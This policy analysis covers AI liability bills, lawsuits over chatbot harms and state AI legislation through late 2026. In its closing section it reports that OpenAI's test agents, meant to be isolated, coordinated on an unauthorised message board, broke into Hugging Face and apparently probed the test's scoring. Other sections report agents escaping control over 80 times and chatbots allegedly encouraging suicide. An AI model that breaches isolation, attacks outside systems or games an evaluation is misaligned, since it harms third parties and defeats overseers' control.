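After the Hugging Face breach, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

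Under this bill, a dangerous capability evaluation could become evidence against the company that ran it. That might discourage testing, but the phrase "reason to know" would make ignorance a poor defence. A prosecutor would have little trouble meeting that standard against OpenAI, which had rated one of its models "high" risk for cybersecurity five months before the breach. The two sides would instead dispute whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable.

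Lori Trahan, co-author of the FRONTIER Act, published her CLAIM Act on 7 October. The Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) described a House Democrat's proposal that day, almost certainly the same one, as draft legislation.

### Bills that would narrow it

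The main federal bill to protect developers is the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It covers errors made when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses an AI product to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil lawsuits over such errors if it published a model card and the product's design specification, told professionals about the product's known limits and failures, and kept this information up to date. Recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing would end the protection. The Senate sent the bill to committee.

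Lummis reasons that a professional who knows a tool's weaknesses is the best person to catch its mistakes. This argument is more convincing for a lawyer checking citations than for a doctor with minutes to decide. Developers can also disclose only the failures they have found.

The White House wanted broader protection. In March 2026 it sent Congress a framework that would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and it asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability, according to The Fulcrum. Tech Policy Press' *September 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) reports that critics of Cruz's bill on waivers from federal rules called it a "liability shield". The bill would mainly affect regulators' powers, not injury claims.

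State safe harbours that would block injured people's claims have done no better. California's SB 813 originally included one, but legislators removed it before the bill passed. Texas enacted a safe harbour in 2025 for companies that follow a recognised risk framework, but it applies to a law that only the state attorney general can enforce.

### Europe's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two directives together. The AI Liability Directive would have changed how courts handle claims based on fault, and the other was to update the EU's 1985 rules on defective products.

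The AI Liability Directive would have let a court order the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presume that the provider had breached its duty if it refused. The court could also have presumed that a breach caused the AI's faulty output if that was reasonably likely. The defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the directive through Parliament, objected. The Commission had probably come to see the directive as expendable, since it was trying to cut regulation and the EU had already adopted new product liability rules in 2024 that gave many victims a simpler claim. JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris on the same day, but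 the withdrawal was part of the Commission's yearly work programme, which it could hardly have put together in response to one speech.

The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The maker of a defective component is also liable, which could include the developer of a model inside someone else's app.

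Only people, not companies, can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or lost personal data. It would therefore not cover the breach at Hugging Face. A job applicant rejected by a biased system could not claim either, though the withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped her.

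### One injury under three sets of rules

Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool what dose of blood thinner to give a patient. The tool overlooks another drug the patient is taking and recommends too high a dose. The doctor follows the advice, and the patient has a serious bleed and sues the developer.

**The withdrawn AI Liability Directive.** Under the directive, a patient who had a bleed after an AI tool recommended the wrong dose for someone taking two drugs could have asked the court to order disclosure of the developer's records. The records might have shown that the developer trained the tool on data with very few patients who took both drugs, in breach of the AI Act's rules on data quality. Because this gap is reasonably likely to have produced the wrong dose, the court would have presumed that it did, unless the developer could show, for example, that a version trained on fuller data made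 the same mistake. The patient would still have had to prove that the dose caused the bleed, and she would have lost if the developer had broken no duty.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a patient who suffers a bleed after a dosing error involving an AI tool can argue that the tool's design was careless because the developer could have checked every dose against a standard list of drug interactions. She can also argue that the tool was defective and unreasonably dangerous, in which case the developer's care is irrelevant. A court might not infer a defect from the bleed alone, because doctors also make dosing errors without AI. The bill allows this inference only for the careless-design claim, so it may not help her with strict liability. The hospital could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was solvent and taking part.

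Under the RISE Act, the patient could not recover from the developer, even if the tool was defective, as long as the developer had published the required documents and warned doctors about the failures it knew of. She could still sue the doctor, who could reply that relying on the tool was reasonable. If the court agreed, she would receive no compensation. If the developer had not disclosed a known problem with the two drugs, it would lose its immunity, but she would still have to prove her case under ordinary law because the bill creates no new claim.

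The revised Product Liability Directive would help this patient more than the directive the Commission withdrew, because she could win without showing that the developer had breached any duty.

### What passed

| Measure | Effect on liability | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (2023) | Wider | Blocked on the Senate floor |
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Wider | Sent to committee |
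| AI Agent Accountability Act (2026) | Wider | Announced |
| CLAIM Act (2026) | Wider | Draft published |
| RISE Act (2025) | Narrower | Sent to committee |
| EU AI Liability Directive (2022) | Wider | Withdrawn |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Wider | In force; covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| California AB 316 (2025) | Slightly wider | In force |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Wider, for companion chatbots | In force |

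California's AB 316, by Assembly member Maggy Krell, has applied since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. Utah barred companies in 2024 from blaming generative AI for breaches of its consumer protection laws. Such laws probably change few verdicts because, as the law firm Dickinson Wright points out, legal doctrine already treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it.

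SB 243 lets people sue companion chatbot companies that injure them by breaking the law's safety rules. They can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law is one of several state laws of 2025 that created private claims over AI, and Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) found legislators proposing more. A New York bill would let people sue over intimate deepfakes of themselves and would allow suits against the websites that host them. Under Virginia's version, a defendant could reduce the damages by apologising before the case began.

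In January 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, a narrow bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The House had not passed it by then.

Bills to allow general claims against AI developers have stalled in the United States, though laws about chatbots and deepfakes have passed there. Europe has extended strict liability to all commercial software. American bills to protect developers from liability have also stalled, so developers are still subject to ordinary negligence and product law. When a bill requiring testing fails, however, there is usually no existing duty to test.

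### Why the broad bills stalled

Party control of the committees explains less here than it did for the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Durbin was the senior Democrat and Hawley was a member. That committee was willing to regulate AI companies, even severely. In April 2026 it unanimously approved another Hawley bill, the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for children and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children to harm themselves (Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026)). The AI LEAD Act was still waiting that June, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

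The AI LEAD Act's breadth is a plausible reason it has not passed, since every business that makes or sells predictive software would have cause to oppose it. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described the bill as unlikely to pass as written and argued that companies would spend money "bubble-wrapping" their tools instead of competing. The EU's revised directive complicates this explanation because it passed despite being broader still. But it updated a law that manufacturers had been subject to for almost 40 years, and it did not single out AI.

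Distrust of private lawsuits also crosses party lines. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, supports the AI LEAD Act, according to RiverBender's *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Republicans have long tried to limit trial lawyers' suits. The Progressive Policy Institute (2025), a think tank close to centrist Democrats, calls private enforcement of AI laws "vigilante actions" by for-profit lawyers and argues that state officials already have the tools they need.

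By the autumn of 2026 the principle of liability had some unexpected supporters. Toyo Keizai's *深刻さを増すハッキング…AIの暴走で急浮上するオープンAIやアンソロピックの"法的責任"* names Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Khan argued that existing law contains no exemption for AI. Anyone who agrees with her can support liability without supporting a bill, and may think a new statute is unnecessary. Huang also risks little by supporting liability, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and the lawsuits would mostly be against its customers.

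The two hacking bills had been public for only two months by early December, so it is too early to call them stalled. They are narrower than the AI LEAD Act and respond to a real incident. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that Hawley argued at a hearing on 30 September that AI developers should face the same liability as other manufacturers, a position that put him at odds with much of his party. Democrats take over the committees in January, but Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor.

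## Court rulings on AI harm

Broad liability bills have stalled in the United States, so people who say AI harmed them have sued under existing law.

A lawsuit's legal weight depends on how far it gets. When a judge refuses to dismiss a case, the claimant has shown only that she would have a valid claim if her allegations were true. A settlement may bring her money, but it creates no legal rule. A jury verdict decides the facts of one case. Only an appellate court's rulings on the law bind other courts, and they bind only the courts below it.

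### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. He became attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app, and in February 2024 they confiscated his phone. He found the phone five days later and killed himself moments after a last exchange with the character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

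On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. The company had argued that its app was a service and therefore outside product liability law. Courts also do not usually treat words and ideas as products, so Conway separated the app's design from its content. Garcia could bring product claims over the lack of age checks, the human mannerisms that the developers gave the characters, and users' inability to block indecent material, but not over the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because training is part of a chatbot's design and shapes much of what it writes.

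The company's other main defence was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives users a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which courts protect, without explaining how they were alike. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a large language model.

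FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Judge Conway's First Amendment analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* "cursory." Companies could also raise a First Amendment objection to a statute that restricts what a model may write.

Conway found that the defendants owed Sewell a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot and supplied the computing power it ran on, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Garcia also accused Google of knowingly assisting the company. Conway found this plausible partly because Google employees had researched the dangers of an earlier model that Garcia said the chatbot was based on.

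Internal safety research can therefore become evidence against the company that paid for it, as test results can under the AI Agent Accountability Act. A law that requires testing would at least stop companies from avoiding such evidence by not looking for dangers.

Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled in January 2026 without publishing the terms, so no appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning. Other judges may adopt it but do not have to.

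### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits over ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it. After his death, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists claims of strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn, along with wrongful death and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law. The parents say ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him detailed instructions.

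OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, pointing out that its terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about suicide, according to Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It also said he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it. His history may help OpenAI on causation, but the argument about its terms could work against it. Product liability usually covers misuse that a manufacturer could foresee, and a company that forbids a use has evidently foreseen it.

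OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 after the Raines sued, without waiting for a ruling. A month later, though, it relaxed other restrictions on conversations about mental health.

More families sued, and in February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). One court handles the questions that coordinated cases share, so an early ruling on whether ChatGPT counts as a product could affect all of them. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still treated OpenAI's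 legal responsibility as an open question.

Courts may have to decide separately whether a chatbot caused each death in a murder-suicide. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to drop the federal suit as a duplicate. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that a chatbot could have caused the suicide without causing the murder, or the reverse. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT caused either death.

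The victims of two mass shootings have a harder case to make because they were not using the chatbot themselves. A federal court in California is hearing more than 30 suits over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. California has required psychotherapists since 1976 to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, but OpenAI argues that this standard should not apply to it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss similar suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Conway's ruling on foreseeable risk should help the Florida plaintiffs, although their judge need not follow it.

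The parents of a 13-year-old girl are suing Google because its Gemini chatbot allegedly helped her plan her suicide. She did not attempt it. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that the family is suing partly under California's companion chatbot law, SB 243. The law's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation could matter a good deal to a claimant without a physical injury.

### A radio host and an airline passenger

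OpenAI won an early defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling the group's money. The journalist soon found that this was false and did not publish it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, two days before the Garcia decision. She found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about its errors. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. The ruling depends heavily on the reader having doubted the output, so it would help OpenAI less against someone who believed the chatbot, as the families in the suicide cases say their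 relatives did.

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the discount and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. A California law, AB 316, now bars much the same defence.

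### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed its own suit, using the same lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent.

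This approach avoids some of the families' difficulties, because a state that sues over deceptive marketing has to show that the company misled people but does not usually have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims to those the states made against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which Meta settled in August. A similar settlement would bring the states money and promises from OpenAI, but it would not produce a ruling on what the law requires.

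### Suits over agents that broke into real systems

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The suit accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST also cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted on their own. AB 316 removes only that defence, so LASST must still prove that OpenAI accessed the systems "knowingly", which raises the same difficulty as the intent requirement in the federal hacking law.

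Another obstacle is that the computer crime law gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computers or data, which here would be Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST says the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, in a case under the Unfair Competition Law, so LASST's argument has some chance. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

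Attorney General Rob Bonta does not face this problem because he can sue on the public's behalf. He filed California's case on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state suit over the cyberattacks, though Iowa's October complaint already included a claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a doctrine covering conduct that harms a whole community. Both are far older than SB 53, and the state had found that SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the breach. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that the danger of its unsafe testing outweighs its social value. He also says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged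 Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The state wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000, but the total could be far larger if it counted every user whom OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct, and a court order on how it tests its models. The order could matter more than the money, because a judge would then supervise a frontier developer's safety practices.

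OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together account for half of the $366 billion in AI venture capital that California attracted in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The industry's economic importance probably helped it defeat SB 1047 and the audit clause in SB 53, but it did not stop the attorney general from suing.

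### How far the cases have got

| Furthest stage by early December 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Filed, with no ruling on liability | Raine; the 33 coordinated ChatGPT suits; more than 30 over Tumbler Ridge; the Florida State University suits; the Gemini suit; ten state suits; LASST's suit |
| Ruling on procedure only | Soelberg estate (suit may continue) |
| Motion to dismiss largely denied, then settlement | Garcia |
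| Judgment without a trial | Walters (OpenAI won) |
| Decision of a small-claims tribunal | Moffatt (the customer won) |
| Jury verdict | None of these cases |
| Appellate precedent | None of these cases |

More than 70 lawsuits over AI harm are at the first stage. Only one claimant, Moffatt, has won a ruling that a company must pay, in a dispute over an airline fare.

### What lawsuits can reach

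Most claimants must have suffered an injury that they can trace to a particular company, though courts can occasionally act sooner. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked after his ex-girlfriend said that he had used it to harass her and would do so again (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). But she could identify the man and describe the danger, and OpenAI had already suspended the account. A claimant worried about a future model could not be as specific, because nobody can identify in advance the people it might help someone poison.

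California's suit comes closest to preventing harm that has not yet happened. But even if Bonta wins, an order would bind only OpenAI, and the judge would first have to decide what safe testing is, a question legislators have also struggled with.

Lawsuits also work badly for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage. Its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. The company would also have no more financial reason to prevent that disaster than to prevent one a tenth of the size, because either would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would help, but courts cannot create an insurance scheme.

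Court cases are also slow. Nearly two years passed between Sewell Setzer's death and the settlement, and developers released several generations of models in that time.

### Do lawsuits reduce the demand for new laws?

There is little sign that legislators dropped any of the stalled bills because they expected the courts to punish careless developers. When California sued, Reuters reported that Congress and the Trump administration were under mounting pressure to regulate. Still, legislators have less reason to write new rules if the courts can already punish such developers, and the actions of the attorneys general give this view some support. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, observe that the eight states "did not wait" for federal AI rules. The Progressive Policy Institute had already argued that state officials have the tools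 they need.

The opposite view is that lawsuits lead companies to seek a statute limiting their liability, like the one nuclear operators obtained in 1957. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the Garcia ruling would bring more suits. He thought they might "extinguish the AI industry", and that Congress's proposed moratorium on state AI laws might reduce that risk.

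The protective bills only partly fit the theory that the lawsuits prompted them. California's SB 813 contained a safe harbour before Conway ruled, so her decision cannot have prompted it. Senator Lummis introduced the RISE Act a month after the ruling, but it concerns mistakes by doctors and other professionals. The White House framework of March 2026 fits better. It came weeks after the Garcia settlement and the coordination of the ChatGPT cases, and it would protect developers when someone else misuses their tools, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did. No public document shows that the lawsuits prompted it.

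There is better evidence that lawsuits increase the demand for stricter laws. Megan Garcia testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2025 and attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss as exhibits (Garcia, 2025). Seven months later, the full committee approved the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for children. In California, legislators cited teenagers' suicides in the findings of AB 1064, a bill to keep unsafe companion chatbots away from children and let parents sue, according to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 but signed SB 243, which the family suing Google over Gemini is now using in its case.

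The deaths may have moved legislators more than the lawsuits did, though the two effects are hard to separate. The suits gave the families lawyers, documents and a public platform. So far, the resulting bills have dealt with children and chatbots, where the victims are identifiable and can testify. The AI Agent Accountability Act is the nearest equivalent for frontier models, but Hawley and Murphy announced it two days after LASST sued, too soon for the suit to have prompted it.

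## Counts of bills, and bills before and after the 2026 security incidents

Most AI laws that American states pass deal with subjects such as deepfakes, so trackers' totals are a poor guide to whether rules for frontier models pass or fail. There are few enough bills on those models to count individually.

### What the trackers count

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted, about 12%. The trade association took its data from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which keeps a database of state bills. An NCSL official said that year that about 1,000 had been introduced and 100 enacted, according to PYMNTS.

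MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, reports the highest totals in its *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, found about half as many bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) covers only bills that affect industry.

| Tracker, for 2025 | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
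| CCIA, from NCSL data | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| Transparency Coalition | Nearly 600 | 73 | 12% |
| Gluck and colleagues | 210 | 20 | 10% |

The share of bills enacted is nearly the same across the lists, although the longest list has almost six times as many bills as the shortest. The share is also not unusual, since less than 15% of all state bills become law on average, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025).

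The totals differ mainly because trackers define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* found that nearly 400 of 1,500 bills in the NCSL database had nothing to do with AI. Removing them left 1,116 AI bills from 2020 to 2025, fewer than CCIA found in the same database for 2025 alone.

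Even the trend depends on how an AI bill is defined. According to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, states introduced under 200 AI bills in 2023 and over 600 in 2024. DU CAID, a project that counts only "core AI bills", found 328 in 2023, no more than that in 2024, and 657 in 2025.

Counts also depend on the cut-off date. CCIA counts only three California AI laws in 2025 because its data stop on 10 July, before the legislature passed SB 53. Gluck and colleagues count a bill as enacted once both houses have passed it, so their count of 20 includes California's AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul had legislators replace. New York lowers the national share of bills enacted because its legislators often introduce the same bill in both houses and trackers count it twice. In CCIA's table, New York enacted 5 of 131 bills, while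 Utah enacted 10 of 14.

Of the 144 laws MultiState counted, 67 concern deepfakes and only 28 impose duties on private companies that develop or use AI. About 3% of the bills Gluck and colleagues followed, or six or seven bills, concerned frontier models. Two of these, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, passed both houses. That is a higher rate than for AI bills in general, but legislators weakened the two bills before they passed.

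Legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced over 800 AI bills by March 2026, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had enacted an AI law fell from 39 to 29, and Brennen thinks federal pressure may have contributed. A handful of states considered frontier bills like California's, but only Illinois was about to enact one. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection for employees of frontier developers.

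### The bills in one table

The main bills on frontier models and AI liability are below. Bills to override state law are left out because they regulate states, not developers.

| Measure | Instruments | Maximum penalty, where reported | Furthest stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | | |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Testing, suspension power | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025 |
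| AI Liability Directive | Liability | Damages | Withdrawal announced February 2025 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Liability | Damages | Adopted 2024 |
| **States** | | | |
| California SB 1047 | Safety plan, testing, audit, release gate | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Safety plan (audit removed) | $1m per violation | Enacted September 2025 |
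| California AB 316 | Liability | Damages | Enacted 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Liability, for companion chatbots | Damages, at least $1,000 per violation | Enacted 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Safety plan, testing, release gate (audit removed) | $10m, then $30m | Signed December 2025, then replaced |
| New York RAISE Act, final text | Safety plan | $1m, then $3m | Enacted March 2026 |
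| Utah HB 286 | Safety plan | $1m, then $3m | Approved in committee; failed March 2026 |
| Virginia verification framework | Voluntary checks | – | Enacted April 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety plan, audit | $1m, then $3m | Enacted July 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary checks, rules for auditors | – | Enacted September 2026 |
| **Congress** | | | |
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Liability | Damages | Blocked in the Senate, December 2023 |
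| Romney's review office bill | Testing, release gate | – | Lapsed January 2025 |
| RISE Act | Less liability | – | In committee since June 2025 |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Testing | At least $1m a day | In committee since September 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Liability | Damages | In committee since 2025 |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Ban on new data centres | – | In committee since March 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plan, audit, suspension power | $1m per violation per day; $10m a day for breaking an emergency order | In committee since July 2026 |
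| AI Kill Switch Act | Suspension power | $20m a day | Introduced July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, licence | 20 years in prison | In committee since September 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability | Damages and criminal penalties | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Liability | Damages | Draft, October 2026 |

The shares below include every bill that contained an instrument in any version, but the instrument counts as enacted only if the final law contains it. The RAISE Act counts once. A suspension power lets officials halt a model already in use.

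| Instrument | Bills that contained it | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Wider liability | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Suspension power | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Model testing | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Independent audit | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Release gate | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Compute limit or ban | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Licence | 1 | 0 | 0% |

These groups are so small that one more law could double a percentage. The figure for liability also overstates the success of liability bills, because the three measures that passed are narrow or update an older law. None of the four American bills to widen liability for AI in general has passed.

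The shares also reflect both the instrument and the legislature that considered it. Congress enacted none of its 11 bills, and every bill with a licence or a ban was in Congress, so the zero shares for licences and bans may be due as much to Congress as to the instruments. Release gates are a clearer case because they also failed in California and New York. Among state bills alone, safety plans survived in three of five, audits in one of four and release gates in neither of two.

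The table also leaves out minor state bills that died early, including some of the frontier bills Brennen mentions, which makes safety plans look more successful than they were. But it makes them look less successful by including five federal proposals that are less than five months old. UC Davis found that successful state bills took a median of 10 months to pass, so it is too soon to call those five failures.

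### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and METR found less evidence that they wanted to steal the answers.

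The breach became public days before two federal bills did. It showed that a developer could lose control of its agents during a safety test, a situation that several laws and bills exempt or barely cover. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of the month, so the response in the following weeks was to more than one company's failures.

### What changed after July 2026

| Measure | Before the breach became public | Afterwards |
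|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July | No change |
| FRONTIER Act | Part of the Great American AI Act draft of 4 June | Introduced 23 July; revision outlined 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Text dated 13 July | Introduced 23 July |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Before the legislature | Signed 9 September |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | In committee | Still in committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No published bill | Introduced 23 September |
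| AI Agent Accountability Act | No published bill | Announced 1 October |
| CLAIM Act | No published bill | Draft published 7 October |

Members of Congress introduced five of the 11 federal proposals in the 11 weeks after OpenAI traced the attack. Two of the five were already in writing when the breach became public. Obernolte said in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that the FRONTIER Act had been "a long time in the making". The AI Agent Accountability Act is the most clearly connected to the breach, because it would make companies answer for hacking by their agents.

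The breach probably influenced the content of the FRONTIER Act more than its timing. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and have a committee amend and vote on the bill in September. That session did not happen in September. Trahan's November revision would widen incident reporting, which became easy to justify after California found that SB 53 did not cover the breach. California published its own proposals the day before Trahan's revision. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

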